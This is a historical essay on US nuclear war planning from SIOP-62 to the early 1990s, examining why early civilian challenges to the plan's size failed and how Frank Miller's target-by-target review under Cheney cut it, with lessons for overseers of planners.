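The results are hardest to interpret when the rival changes both the inputs and the method. Suppose a health ministry's planner calculates that a region needs 600 hospital beds, and an outside team calculates 400. If the outside team runs the ministry's inputs through its own model and gets 580, the difference in method accounts for only 20 beds and the inputs for the other 180. The team can then replace the inputs one at a time to find the ones that matter. The ministry should also run the team's inputs through its own model, because the split between method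 and inputs may be different.

It is best to reproduce the planner's answer with the planner's inputs before changing anything. If the rival model can't come close, its builders need to explain the discrepancy before anyone relies on its other results.

In another dispute involving Kaysen, the two sides agreed on most of the analysis. McNamara wanted to buy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 Polaris submarines. His analyst Alain Enthoven defended these numbers with a curve showing that each additional weapon would add less damage than the one before, and argued for buying weapons until the curve was flat. Kaysen told WGBH that he accepted the curve but asked how flat it had to be. He and the President's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought that 500 or 600 missiles and between half and two-thirds of the submarines would be enough, partly because intelligence analysts had just lowered their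 estimate of Soviet forces.

Sharing the curve turned a technical argument into a choice a President could make, but the administration still bought what McNamara had asked for. Kaysen attributed this partly to politics. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and the Air Force was asking for far more missiles than McNamara.

### When the rival lacks the real data

Planners usually object that a rival plan or simulation was built without the real data. The objection is sound if the missing data could reverse the rival's conclusion, so the overseer should ask which figure is wrong and how large the error would have to be to change the result.

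Kaysen's sketch shows why the answer depends on which conclusion is in dispute. If American intelligence had missed two-thirds of the essential targets, the list would have grown from 88 aim points to 264, still only a quarter of the number in SIOP-62. Power's doubts about the intelligence would therefore have barely weakened the claim that a much smaller plan was possible. But they would have been a very good reason not to carry it out, because a few undetected missiles could have killed millions of Americans.

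The reply is also weak when the dispute is about the objective. Kennedy could not have determined from secret figures whether killing half the Soviet population was an appropriate response to a defeat in Germany.

The overseer can largely remove the objection by having the planner and the rival agree on inputs before either sees any results. They list every figure that both calculations need, and write down one number where they agree and a range where they don't. The rival then runs its model at both ends of each range. A planner who later calls an agreed figure unrealistic has to explain what has changed since. The Joint Chiefs' definition of a war game, from November 1961, already called for rules set in advance and "plausible planning factors", but it left open who would judge whether the factors were plausible.

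That is a serious gap, because a planner who must agree to every input can block the challenge. WSEG had faced this problem in 1954, when the Joint Chiefs told it to agree with the armed services on the assumptions and scope of a study of biological weapons. Its research director, the physicist William Shockley, protested that the organizations with a stake in the program would control its evaluation. Donald Quarles, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for research, replied that without agreement the services could reject the conclusions by calling the assumptions unrealistic. The Chiefs dropped the requirement. Seven years later, Power rejected the Navy's simulation for unrealistic assumptions, the objection Quarles had predicted.

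Both men had a point, and an overseer can accommodate them by requiring the parties to agree only on matters of fact, such as test results and numbers of weapons. The planner should have no say in the scope of the challenge or the objectives it examines. If the two sides can't agree on a figure or a range, the overseer should decide. In Omaha, Power had that authority, and he was also the planner.

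Some figures may be too sensitive to share with the rival. The planner can still tell the overseer whether the true value lies within the range the rival used. If it does, and the conclusion holds across that range, the rival did not need the exact figure.

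## Why the early challenges changed so little

SIOP-62 would have sent over 3,200 weapons in a single full attack. Ten years later the war plan offered five attacks, and the smallest still used about 3,200 weapons. In the meantime Eisenhower's science adviser, the Army, the Navy, Kennedy's staff and his Secretary of Defense all objected to the plan's size or its rigidity. They were often right, notably about fire and fallout. They achieved little mainly because of who could see the plan, who ruled on objections to it and what its overseers thought approval meant.

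### Who could see the plan

Burr (2018) recounts in *The Creation of SIOP-62* that the plan's architects gave it its own secrecy category, Extremely Sensitive Information, so that only people with a need to know would see the documents. The category has outlasted the SIOP. The U.S. Navy's 2023 instruction *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* covers both the renamed category and material classified under the old name.

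Some of this secrecy was necessary, because a defender who knew the bombers' routes and arrival times could have prepared for them. But a critic did not need the routes to contest the plan's assumptions. Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63 sets out the disputed dud rates, the weather factor and the dissents, and according to its preface, it contains nothing from the extremely sensitive category. The assumptions most worth contesting were therefore less secret than the targets, and an overseer could have asked for them separately.

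Secrecy also kept outsiders from helping. The first newspaper article Burr knows of that mentions the SIOP appeared in December 1973. In 1981 the Navy opened Admiral Burke's papers on the first plan. Two doctoral students worked through them, mostly taking notes because the archive tightly restricted copying. The Navy closed the files again before either student had published.

Officials with access to the plan usually got a briefing, in which the planners chose what to show. The Joint Chiefs had the most access. A liaison group in Omaha reported to them while the staff wrote SIOP-63, and the Chiefs received advance copies just before the final review, followed by two days of presentations. McNamara saw part of the presentation the next day. Kennedy got his briefing in September 1962, six weeks after the plan took effect.

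General Lemnitzer then sent Kennedy the briefing book, but suggested keeping it in the Chiefs' war room when the President was not using it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. His reason was that the plan changed often and officers there could keep the book current. He promised to deliver it to the White House within minutes, but the President would still have had to send for it each time he wanted to check something.

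In March 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew to Omaha to learn about the plan. General Bruce Holloway, who then held both of Power's old posts, reported afterwards in a cable that certain aspects "were deliberately not gone into" (Burr 2005, *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*). A visitor can't ask about an omission he doesn't know about, so an overseer should ask at the end of any briefing what the briefers left out and on whose orders.

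### Who wrote the plan and who settled the disputes

In November 1960 Blackburn counted 146 members of the planning staff from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marine Corps. Every division chief came from the Air Force. Any division with a Navy deputy chief also had a more senior Air Force deputy.

The official rationale was that each service should take part roughly in proportion to the forces it supplied. By that rule the Air Force had no more than its share, because SAC alone supplied 84 percent of the weapons in the next plan. The rule makes sense for working out routes and schedules, which requires people who know the aircraft. But the staff also decided how to interpret the guidance and measure damage, and supplying most of the bombers gave the Air Force no special claim to make those decisions.

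Blackburn also saw that a service with few people in Omaha would later have few who could judge the plan, because officers learned how it worked by helping to write it. He thought a service might need experienced planners to influence future plans, and he wanted the Army to take a much larger part in the planning. He warned that the Joint Chiefs could gradually lose touch with the country's main war plan.

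Once the first plan was complete, Power cut the staff to 186 people, 129 of them from the Air Force. The deputy director pointed out that the staff was unlikely to grow again, because anyone asking for more people would have to show a deficiency in the plan, and the staff had produced the plan successfully. The other services therefore couldn't get the extra people they needed in Omaha to find deficiencies until they had already found some.

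Power decided disputes within the staff, and he was fairer than his critics might have expected. Of the nine rulings in SAC's history, five went against SAC's own representative, including one on how to define the alert force. But most of these disputes concerned a single figure or rule. In June 1961 the Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives attacked the whole method, which Power had used to produce the first plan.

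The Atlantic representative wanted the shortest target list that would satisfy the policy, fewer weapons assigned to it, and a reserve to use after the results of the first attack were known. He also thought the plan should aim to neutralize enemy strengths instead of destroying them completely. The Pacific representative predicted another plan in which the planners would find a use for every available weapon, and called for "a searching analysis of methodology and philosophy". Power passed both sets of comments to the Joint Chiefs, attached to a study in which he assured them that the staff had already made improvements. He still believed, as he had told them in February, that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan.

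The Chiefs could have overruled Power. In January 1962, when the Pacific commander objected to the way the staff allowed for losses before launch, Power replied that the Chiefs had heard this objection at a briefing and had not ordered a change. He could reasonably take their silence as consent, and the method stayed in place without anyone having to defend it. Overseers should answer the objections they hear in writing, even when they reject them.

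### The questions of 1961

McNamara called the fallout the first plan would cause "fantastic", according to the National Security Archive. In March 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs to review how the planning staff was organized and how it worked. The questions were good, but the Chiefs then directed the planning staff, whose work was in doubt, to study its own methods, including its damage criteria, assurance of delivery and system of target points. One result was the June study that dismissed firestorms.

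Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the Pentagon and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, tried to be more specific. He had already written *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)* (1960), a list of questions about the Chiefs' broader plan for a war with the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 he drafted a new national security policy for the Defense Department. He expected the military bureaucracy to attack it, so he also wrote *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements* (1961), which explained why operations had to change.

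On May 9 the Joint Chiefs sent the main commanders the draft policy and a covering memorandum from Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric. Ellsberg had drafted the memorandum, according to Burr. It asked what the military could do, soon and in the longer term, to give the President more choices. Gilpatric and McNamara particularly wanted to be able to hold forces in reserve, to spare cities and centers of government, and to leave particular countries out of an attack.

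The commanders agreed that flexibility was desirable but urged caution. They said American forces could not yet avoid the enemy's cities, because too few of those forces would survive a Soviet attack. The Chiefs and Power also listed the options a President already had, such as exempting a country before the attack began or recalling the bombers after takeoff.

The word "option" was also already in use. SIOP-62 had sixteen options, but Kaysen found that they all had the same target list and differed only in how many bombers and missiles there had been time to prepare. An overseer who asked whether the plan contained options would have been told yes, which was true but unhelpful. The overseer would have learned more by asking what the smallest attack the President could order was and how many people it would kill.

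Ellsberg wrote a question about how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China alone if the military carried out its existing plans (as worded in Knight Ridder's *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*). He recalled in an interview with The Real News that the deputy national security adviser sent it to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name. He said the answer was a graph that began at 275 million deaths on the first day and rose from there.

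Lemnitzer's reply was still secret in 2011, so Ellsberg's figure depends on his own account. The figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Unredacted reports an official estimate of 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese deaths, and Burr cites another of 285 million for the full force. All these estimates were probably too low, because the planners ignored fire.

The question was short and plain, and anyone could understand the answer, but the planners only had to give a number. They did not have to justify so many deaths, produce a plan that caused fewer, or keep deaths in the next plan below a set limit.

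### New guidance, similar damage

The next guidance reached Omaha on October 30, 1961, three months later than the staff had wanted. It divided the plan into three tasks. Task I was to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, and Task II was to destroy other military forces outside the major cities. Task III covered military targets inside cities and selected industry and government centers. The planners had to combine the tasks into five attacks. Two were preemptive, meaning the United States would strike first on clear warning of an enemy attack. The other three were responses to an attack already on its way.

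Some of the earlier criticism led to specific instructions for planners in the new guidance. According to the National Security Archive, the commandant of the Marine Corps had worried that the first plan would strike communist countries whether or not they had joined the war. The new guidance required the ability to spare China or any of the Soviet Union's allies. It also required the staff to add up fallout from successive weapons, as critics had wanted.

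The guidance did much less to limit the size of the attack. It required a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear targets, the same percentage as before. It also reserved enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. SAC's historian notes that this figure was meant only to set the size of the force for Task III, so it wasn't quite an order to destroy 70 percent of every city. But the Chiefs set no maximum on damage and told the planners to use the available forces to achieve as much of the plan's objectives as possible, so each new missile could become a reason for a larger attack.

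If two of the five attacks needed the same forces, the planners were to favor the largest attack, which carried out all three tasks. The most restrained response, a strike against nuclear forces alone after warning of an attack, had the lowest priority for forces. Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it, and by 1971 it was no longer on the list of options.

SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962 with 3,419 weapons, almost exactly the number Kaysen had counted in SIOP-62, and the staff expected 3,711 by December. SAC's historian credited the plan with as many as 4,000 courses of action. One insider, quoted by Burr, later called it "five choices for massive retaliation". Both could be accurate, because a plan can allow thousands of combinations that are all enormous attacks. McNamara later explained that in a crisis he could have cut the attack back to the right scale. He would have had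 to make choices in hours or minutes that had taken the staff eight months.

### "No need for disapproval"

On June 19, 1962, the day before his briefing in Omaha, McNamara received advice on whether to approve the plan from two of his senior officials, Alain Enthoven and Fred Payne, who handled strategic weapons in the Pentagon's engineering office. They wrote that there would be "no need for disapproval", since the staff had followed the guidance. They listed their concerns under potential problem areas, but censors have removed the list. They suggested making any changes during the plan's regular updates.

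This was a reasonable way to treat a staff that had just done what it was told. But it meant that approval only tested whether the plan followed the guidance, and even that test was lenient, because the plan passed while still exceeding the Chiefs' fallout limits. Nobody had to reconsider the guidance after seeing the plan it produced.

During the briefing, McNamara asked for tables showing the number of weapons, expected damage, surviving Soviet forces and casualties under each option. In July he put the request in writing, with a deadline of October 1 and Enthoven as his representative. The plan took effect on August 1, and he had approved it at least two months before the figures he needed to judge it were due.

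The plan's regular updates also changed little. In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs called their changes to the guidance for SIOP-64 "minor in nature" and said that a significant departure from SIOP-63 was neither necessary nor desirable. The version in force when Nixon took office in 1969 was a revision of SIOP-64, with the same basic options.

Later reviews divided the work in a way that made the problem hard to see. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff examined the SIOP guidance in 1964, they left out changes to the plan itself, which they considered a matter for the approval process. But that process, as Payne and Enthoven had described it, only checked whether the plan followed the guidance. A reviewer would have needed to consider the guidance and the plan together to see the effect of the 90 percent requirement.

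### The Nixon and Carter reviews

Nixon and Kissinger received their first briefing on the plan a week after the inauguration in January 1969. The options startled both men, partly because they did not believe a President could use any of them in a crisis. A White House committee later recorded the size of each attack as of 1971, and Burr gives the figures.

| Attack | Main targets | Weapons | Installations |
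|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces and high command | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | The above and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | All of the above, plus targets in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear forces, high command and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All of the above, plus targets in cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

A President who chose the smallest attack over the largest would have reduced the number of weapons by less than a quarter.

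Kissinger asked for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs argued in a 1969 report that the plan was fine and that trying to change it would weaken it. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird forwarded the report with a cover memo, on which Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" By July 1970 Kissinger was calling the plan the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study.

In August, Laird ordered a detailed, quantitative analysis of the plan. The Chiefs prepared it over eight months with help from his own analysts. The White House committee drew on their work when it concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could not significantly limit the damage to the United States. WSEG had warned of much the same thing in 1960. Yet attacking Soviet nuclear forces remained a key objective in the guidance that followed.

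In early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, to lead a panel on whether the plans could be adapted to a crisis. The document index *Cold War/World War III (1945-1992)* quotes notes written for Kissinger that July on the Pentagon's targeting study. According to the notes, the existing plan made "no effort to control escalation or plan for limited options". The panel proposed keeping the major attacks and adding selective and limited ones.

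This idea took another four years to reach the plan. SAC had been studying smaller attacks on its own, but its commander said in April 1973 that designing them would require a presidential directive. Nixon signed one in January 1974. That April, James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, issued an employment policy that turned the directive into instructions for the planners, and the resulting plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976.

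Nixon wanted limited attacks that a President might use, and his directive started work on them, but it left the calculations for the large attacks much as Kistiakowsky had found them. The employment policy set detailed requirements for the large attacks and discussed the limited ones only in general terms. It called for moderate damage to about 70 percent of the economic base that supported the enemy's war effort, and it allowed damage expectancies of 90 percent or more. The damage calculations still counted only blast.

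President Carter's administration reviewed targeting again, and by the end of the 1970s it had issued guidance that gave less importance to preventing the enemy's economic recovery. Burr dates the first real change in the structure of the attack options to the late 1970s, and thinks presidents did not have usable limited options until then or the early 1980s. But like the earlier reviews, this one ended in new instructions. Civilians did not examine the plan itself in detail until near the end of the 1980s.

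### The case for the planners

The planners had serious answers to their critics. They wrote the first plan in four months, and SAC's historian claims it was generally recognized as the best anyone could have produced in that time. He was not neutral, but even Miller, a Navy officer, rated SAC's targeting well above that of the other services. The historian David Rosenberg, whom Burr quotes, called SIOP-62 a "technical triumph" but also compared it to the Schlieffen Plan, the notoriously inflexible plan Germany went to war with in 1914. The staff had twice as long to write SIOP-63, but it had to assign many aircraft different targets under different options. It had no extra people and managed by working longer days.

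The planners also faced real uncertainty. In September 1961, Power questioned the estimate of Soviet missile sites, pointing out that usable photographs covered only 10 percent of the Soviet Union. But the possibility of undiscovered sites was little reason to send a fourth weapon to a known site.

Kaysen, who wanted a much smaller plan, gave a fair account of why the military resisted flexibility. A surprise attack might destroy most of the American force, and the planners feared that the remainder could hurt the Soviets only by striking cities. An attack might also cut off the commanders, and the surviving crews would more easily know which plan to follow if there was only one. And the Soviets might be more tempted to attack if they learned that the American plan had become more flexible.

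Later evidence supported the second fear. A Pentagon study that Kissinger requested in 1969 found that American command centers could order a prepared attack but could not conduct a limited nuclear war. In 1973, some of Kissinger's advisers at the State Department warned that planning for controlled escalation might weaken deterrence. The planners therefore had good reasons to offer few options. But none of these arguments required the main option to be so large, because the staff could have kept a single rigid plan and assigned fewer weapons to each target.

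The planners' best defense is that they did what the country's leaders asked, and officers can't be expected to ignore a requirement that three administrations endorsed. According to Kaysen, Eisenhower himself approved the target list and chose the levels of damage and assurance from those in Study 2009. McNamara's Pentagon accepted the 90 percent requirement again in 1961, and Schlesinger's allowed 90 percent or more in 1974.

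This defense is only partly right. Study 2009 drew on SAC's earlier war plans, so Eisenhower was choosing from options SAC had helped shape. The staff then planned to exceed the minimum for delivery. Eisenhower had also chosen his percentages before anyone had worked out the resulting plan, and he reportedly said that the first report he received on it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

The Joint Chiefs had less excuse in 1961, because by then they had a finished plan to learn from. The staff could have planned strikes on a sample of real targets at 90 percent and again at 70, and the Chiefs could have compared the weapons needed, the fallout and the deaths before they wrote 90 percent into the guidance again.

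## What made a real review possible in the late 1980s

The first civilians to examine the war plan target by target worked for Franklin Miller, a career official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Miller was directly in charge of American nuclear targeting policy from 1985 to 2001, according to NucleCast's *The Honorable Frank Miller*. Miller, who was not campaigning for disarmament, had read directives from successive Secretaries of Defense calling for limited attacks, but nobody mentioned such attacks when he heard the briefing on the plan.

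The most detailed account of his review is in *The Bomb*, a 2020 history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, which Friedemann's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!* quotes at length. Kaplan interviewed officials who took part, so his version may favor the reviewers over the officers in Omaha. But Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense who authorized the review, described the plan in similar terms in a 2000 interview.

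Accounts differ on when the review took place. Perkovich's *The Bomb Still Ticks* (2020) places the work of Miller and his colleague Gil Klinger in the Reagan administration, which ended in January 1989. Kaplan said in NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America* that the work began under Reagan and continued under George H. W. Bush. According to The Cipher Brief, Cheney recalled ordering a review in 1990.

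The work probably happened in two stages. Under Reagan, Miller began to learn how far the plan had strayed from its guidance. The target-by-target review depended on Cheney's authority, so it can't have started before he took office, about two months after Bush's inauguration.

### How the reviewers got in

An insider named Ohlert told Miller that the planning staff in Omaha ignored the directives from Washington, and that the Joint Chiefs sometimes helped the staff hide this. He said the staff had thoroughly worked out and rehearsed only one option, the largest.

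Ohlert also explained how the plan could appear to include the option that every Secretary of Defense since 1962 had ordered, one that spared cities. The staff's version exempted only 24 "urban areas", which left many other large cities on the target list. A reviewer had to see how the staff defined an urban area to learn what the option would do. The definition was a circle containing 95 percent of a city's residents. Many factories, military sites and government buildings lay outside those circles, so the planners could aim at them without officially attacking the city.

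Miller found a similar problem with the limited options. He asked an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, how many incoming missiles Soviet radar could tell apart. The analyst said 200, and that any larger attack would look like one huge blob. The smallest "limited" option in the plan used nearly 1,000 missiles, so this one figure from outside the planning staff was enough to show that the Soviets could not have recognized any of these attacks as limited. Every limited option also included bombers, which would arrive hours after the missiles, because the bomber, missile and submarine commanders had each demanded a part.

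Officers on the Joint Chiefs' staff fiercely resisted Miller's inquiries, but Cheney's mandate gave him the authority to continue. A lieutenant colonel from the planning staff was on a two-year assignment to Miller's office, partly, some suspected, to keep an eye on him. The colonel enabled Miller to continue by giving him the Blue Book, a very thick manual of the formulas and premises that the planners used to match weapons to targets. A President choosing an attack in a crisis would have had only the Black Book, a thin binder of options.

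The team now had both the planners' rules and their target database, and could ask why any given target was on the list and why it needed so many weapons.

### The targets and the rules behind them

One target was a bomber base at Tiksi, in the Soviet Arctic, where planes could land after attacking the United States. For more than half the year, the base was too cold and windy to use. The plan sent 17 weapons to the area within five miles of it, whatever the season.

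The planners also aimed at Soviet tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the mill's ore and the mine that produced the ore. When Klinger asked why, his liaison officer said that the Soviets could rebuild the tanks if any part of the chain survived. That might be a good reason in a long conventional war, but in this war thousands of other nuclear weapons would already have hit the country, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have reopened the mine.

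Another 725 weapons would have hit the Soviet transportation network. Klinger worked out from the Blue Book and talks with analysts that the staff targeted every railway yard above a certain capacity and every railway bridge above a certain length. Logistics specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the team that these thresholds were arbitrary. The Soviet military didn't use some of the largest yards and longest bridges, and the planners had not targeted road bridges at all. The team could challenge hundreds of weapons by contesting the two thresholds, without debating each bridge.

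One of the analysts told Klinger, "We've been waiting for you for a long time." People with the relevant knowledge apparently already had doubts, but nobody with the authority to act on those doubts had asked about them.

Miller's team did not win every argument. The plan assigned 69 weapons to a missile defense site near Moscow because the guidance required near-certain destruction and SAC's intelligence officers believed that each Soviet interceptor would probably stop an incoming warhead. The team thought the number was insane, but all 69 weapons were still in the plan when the review ended. After the Cold War, Western inspectors found that the site could not have shot down a single warhead. The review had exposed arbitrary rules, but this mistake was in an intelligence estimate, and the reviewers had no better estimate to offer.

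### The circle around Moscow

Klinger's team had the coordinates of every target printed out and plotted on a huge map of the Soviet Union. Around each point, the Pentagon's graphics staff drew the area that the assigned weapon would destroy. Klinger then drew a fifty-mile circle around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it, many of them more powerful than a megaton (a million tons of TNT). The figure of 689 comes from Kaplan's book; in interviews he has also given it as about 700 and as 500.

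The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* gives fifty miles as the circle's radius. If that is right, the circle covered about 7,850 square miles, or one weapon for every 11 square miles. Based on Lynn Eden's estimate of the area a 300-kiloton bomb would burn, even if half the weapons had failed to arrive, the rest could have burned an area two or three times the size of the circle.

Item-by-item checking missed this duplication because each item could be correct on its own. The Strategy Bridge describes three targets in Moscow within range of one weapon: a factory, the headquarters of the Ministry of Defense and a railway yard. The planners had assigned weapons to each target separately, and they assigned several to each because the plan required high confidence of destroying it.

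Suppose each weapon has a 70 percent chance of success, and the plan requires a 90 percent chance of destroying each of three targets. Two weapons give 91 percent, so the planners assign two to each target, six in all. But if any one of these weapons would destroy all three targets, the six together have a better than 99.9 percent chance of destroying them, and two would have been enough. A reviewer who rechecked the calculation for each target separately would find no mistake. The reviewer would have to add up the weapons aimed at the same place to see the excess. *Reining in Nuclear War Planners* (Tannenwald, 2020) quotes Kaplan's description of the plan as an aggregate of "compartmentalized calculations".

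The staff that wrote SIOP-63 used a computer to group neighboring installations under shared aim points. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Bomb' offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility* therefore overstates the case for the period as a whole when it blames planners who never plotted the targets in relation to one another. By the 1980s, though, such grouping clearly did not prevent separate assignments from accumulating.

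A high count does not by itself prove that a plan has too many weapons. Moscow had command bunkers and missile defenses as well as the Soviet government, so even a planner who used weapons sparingly would have aimed many there. The reviewers could use the count to decide where to look and the Blue Book to find out why the weapons were there.

It also impressed people who might not have been moved by a list of rules. Few officers, even on the planning staff, had known how much duplication there was. The Joint Staff officers who had resisted Miller were stunned to learn how much their colleagues in Omaha had kept from them. In the interview quoted by The Cipher Brief, Cheney also recalled that the number of weapons going to some areas made little sense, because "we just added stuff over the years" and never went back to look.

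### A plan without a requirement

While American and Soviet negotiators were working on a treaty to reduce nuclear arms, Miller asked an officer at SAC headquarters whether the planners could still accomplish their mission with a specific, smaller number of weapons. According to Kaplan in *Trump's nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of "The Bomb"* (Stover, 2020), the officer replied that his staff didn't deal with that kind of question, and that it took the weapons it had and assigned them to the targets on its list.

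According to Kaplan, a rule from 1960 barred the planning staff, who knew the targets best, from working out how many weapons the country needed. The Navy's admirals had wanted the rule because they feared that the Air Force would use the plan to control the Navy's arsenal and budget.

SAC did argue for more weapons. General Jack Chain, who commanded it in the late 1980s, told Congress that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets. But the staff kept finding targets for whatever weapons arrived, so the target list was not independent evidence of need. An overseer can test for this by asking what the planner would leave out with a tenth fewer resources and what it would add with a tenth more. If it would always add more of the same, it is probably basing its requirements on the resources available.

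### How much the plan shrank

The team cut the number of strategic weapons the plan required from about 12,000 to 5,888. Kaplan told NPR that in this first cut the team kept the policy on what to hit and questioned only how many weapons were needed to hit it. The reviewers had also made compromises, and he thinks a stricter review could have cut more. Later the planners removed all the targets in Eastern Europe, mainly air defense sites that missiles would have destroyed to clear a path for bombers. Further cuts brought the requirement down to 3,500.

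Kristensen gives two other counts, both of targets. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (2001), a study of declassified planning documents, reports that several years of internal review reduced the number. *Nuclear Futures* (1998) quotes a different pair of figures from a September 1992 speech by General Lee Butler, SAC's last commander.

| Account | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Strategic weapons required | about 12,000 | 5,888, then 3,500 |
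| Kristensen (2001) | Targets | about 16,000 in the mid-1980s | about 7,000 in 1991 |
| Butler | Targets | 10,000 | eventually about 2,000 |

Kristensen's later study is probably the best source on the number of targets, because it gives dates. Butler's figures could describe the same decline if his 10,000 refers to 1989, when he said the rethinking began. In that case, thousands of targets had been removed before the Berlin Wall fell. But he may have been counting something different, such as aim points instead of installations.

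The number of weapons per aim point changed much less. A SAC study completed in 1991 used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight aim points, or 2.5 each, compared with about three in SIOP-62. The study assumed that one arriving warhead would be enough for each aim point, so the others were spares in case some failed to arrive. Because the ratio had fallen only slightly in thirty years, most of the later savings had to come from shortening the list of aim points.

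### Cheney, Powell and Butler

Cheney asserted his authority over the military early. The Los Angeles Times' *Life After START* describes how he publicly rebuked the Air Force chief of staff in the spring of 1989 for bargaining with Congress over new nuclear weapons. He also disliked that the Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs had taken opposing positions on arms control under Reagan. In the Miller Center's *Richard B. Cheney Oral History*, he recalls working hard to settle such differences inside the Pentagon with General Colin Powell, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1989. An officer who objected to Miller's questions could therefore no longer count on the chairman to side with him against the Secretary.

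Powell endorsed removing the Eastern European targets, and he was willing to go further with weapons outside the SIOP. He told the Miller Center in 2011 that he had pressed Cheney to eliminate the Army's nuclear weapons. In 1991 Powell got all the service chiefs to agree to give up most short-range nuclear weapons, and President Bush approved the idea in ten minutes.

Butler took command of SAC on January 25, 1991, and asked the planning staff for a copy of the SIOP during his first week, according to *Nuclear Targeting Strategy* (2017). He then went through the targets himself. He had a practical reason to understand them, since he took part in monthly exercises to practice advising the President during a nuclear attack. He describes these exercises in Santa Clara University's *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, where he also recalls being "chilled" by a history that nobody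 had let him see before. Butler used his position to question the planners' methods, which General Power had defended from outsiders when he held the same post.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the review. Kaplan gives most of it to Miller's team, with help from sympathetic officers. Cheney told the Miller Center that the Defense Department had started the review entirely on its own, without pressure from Congress. In his 1992 speech, Butler said that "we" had abandoned global war with the Soviet Union as the basis for planning as early as October 1989, and that a complete reexamination of the targets followed. Butler did not yet command SAC in October 1989, so he can hardly have meant that SAC alone was responsible.

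These accounts are compatible if they describe different steps. Miller's team had started work before Butler took over, and the Eastern European targets were already gone. But Butler could change the planning staff's habits from inside, which no civilian in Washington had managed to do.

### Was it the review or the end of the Cold War?

A rival explanation is that the plan shrank because the Soviet threat did, which is clearly true of the Eastern European targets. Kristensen dates their removal to June 1990, after the region's communist governments had fallen but eighteen months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Kaplan told NPR that they were removed when the Soviet Union fell apart, but that is too late.

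The end of the Cold War doesn't explain the first cut nearly as well. Kaplan places the cut before the removal of the Eastern European targets, and the faults that led to it had nothing to do with Soviet intentions. Tiksi was as cold in 1975, and the thresholds for railway bridges would have been arbitrary even if the Soviets had become more hostile. Cheney was openly skeptical of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and worried that a hard-liner might replace him. He supported the review because he thought it would show which weapons the country could safely give up. Still, if Cheney gave the order in late 1989 or 1990, the reviewers did much of their work while the Soviet position in Europe was collapsing, which must have made their conclusions easier to accept.

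Arms control probably influenced the result more than Kaplan's account suggests. The 1989 Los Angeles Times editorial already described a possible Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, that could cut both sides' nuclear missiles by half. The review then cut the requirement by about half, to 5,888, just under the 6,000 warheads that Kristensen lists for the treaty. The later figure of 3,500 matches the one he lists for its successor, START II. This may be partly coincidence, but the reviewers may also have known from the negotiations roughly what number they had to reach.

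The review also helped START. Kaplan told Stover that the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty readily because they had seen Miller's results. The prospect of a treaty gave the Pentagon a reason to ask how few weapons would be enough, and officers had grounds to believe the answer because of the review. Earlier arms control talks had produced no such review, but the treaties of the 1970s mostly capped arsenals instead of cutting them, so the planners could comply without giving up many targets.

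Budget pressure also helps explain why Cheney sponsored the review. In late 1989 he told the service chiefs that if they did not adjust to the changing world themselves, somebody would do it to them. He was planning to reduce the armed forces by about a quarter and wanted to show Congress that he could tell essential weapons from surplus ones. But a budget cut alone would have forced the planners to drop some weapons without revealing that three separate assignments covered the same part of Moscow.

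Each earlier challenger lacked something Miller had. Kistiakowsky had only a few days of briefings, Kissinger's briefers deliberately left things out, and Laird relied largely on the Joint Chiefs for his analysis. Miller had the target database and the formulas, a Secretary who wanted the answer, and help from people inside the planning system. He also stayed in charge of targeting for sixteen years, while most presidents and defense secretaries left just as they were learning what to ask.

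A single case can't show how much each of these advantages contributed. Finding the faults seems to have required access, since nobody could have discovered the bridge rule from a briefing, and acting on the faults required authority. The end of the Cold War probably had more effect on how far the cuts went and how little the military fought them.

### What later presidents still faced

The planners soon recovered much of their influence. US Strategic Command replaced SAC in June 1992. When the Secretary's office wanted an in-depth study of strategic forces later that year, the Joint Staff and the Air Force considered the study Strategic Command's job, according to the Nautilus Institute's *STRATCOM's View*.

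Kristensen finds that the command's preferred force of 1992 essentially became national policy. The command's 1993 study, Sun City, compared arsenals using a "penalty for capability lost". Under that rule, any deep cut scored badly unless the remaining weapons became more flexible and could still threaten the full range of targets. The study largely determined the outcome of the Clinton administration's 1994 review of nuclear forces. A reviewer who checked the scores would have missed the main assumption, that losing a capability should always count against an arsenal, even if nobody needed that capability.

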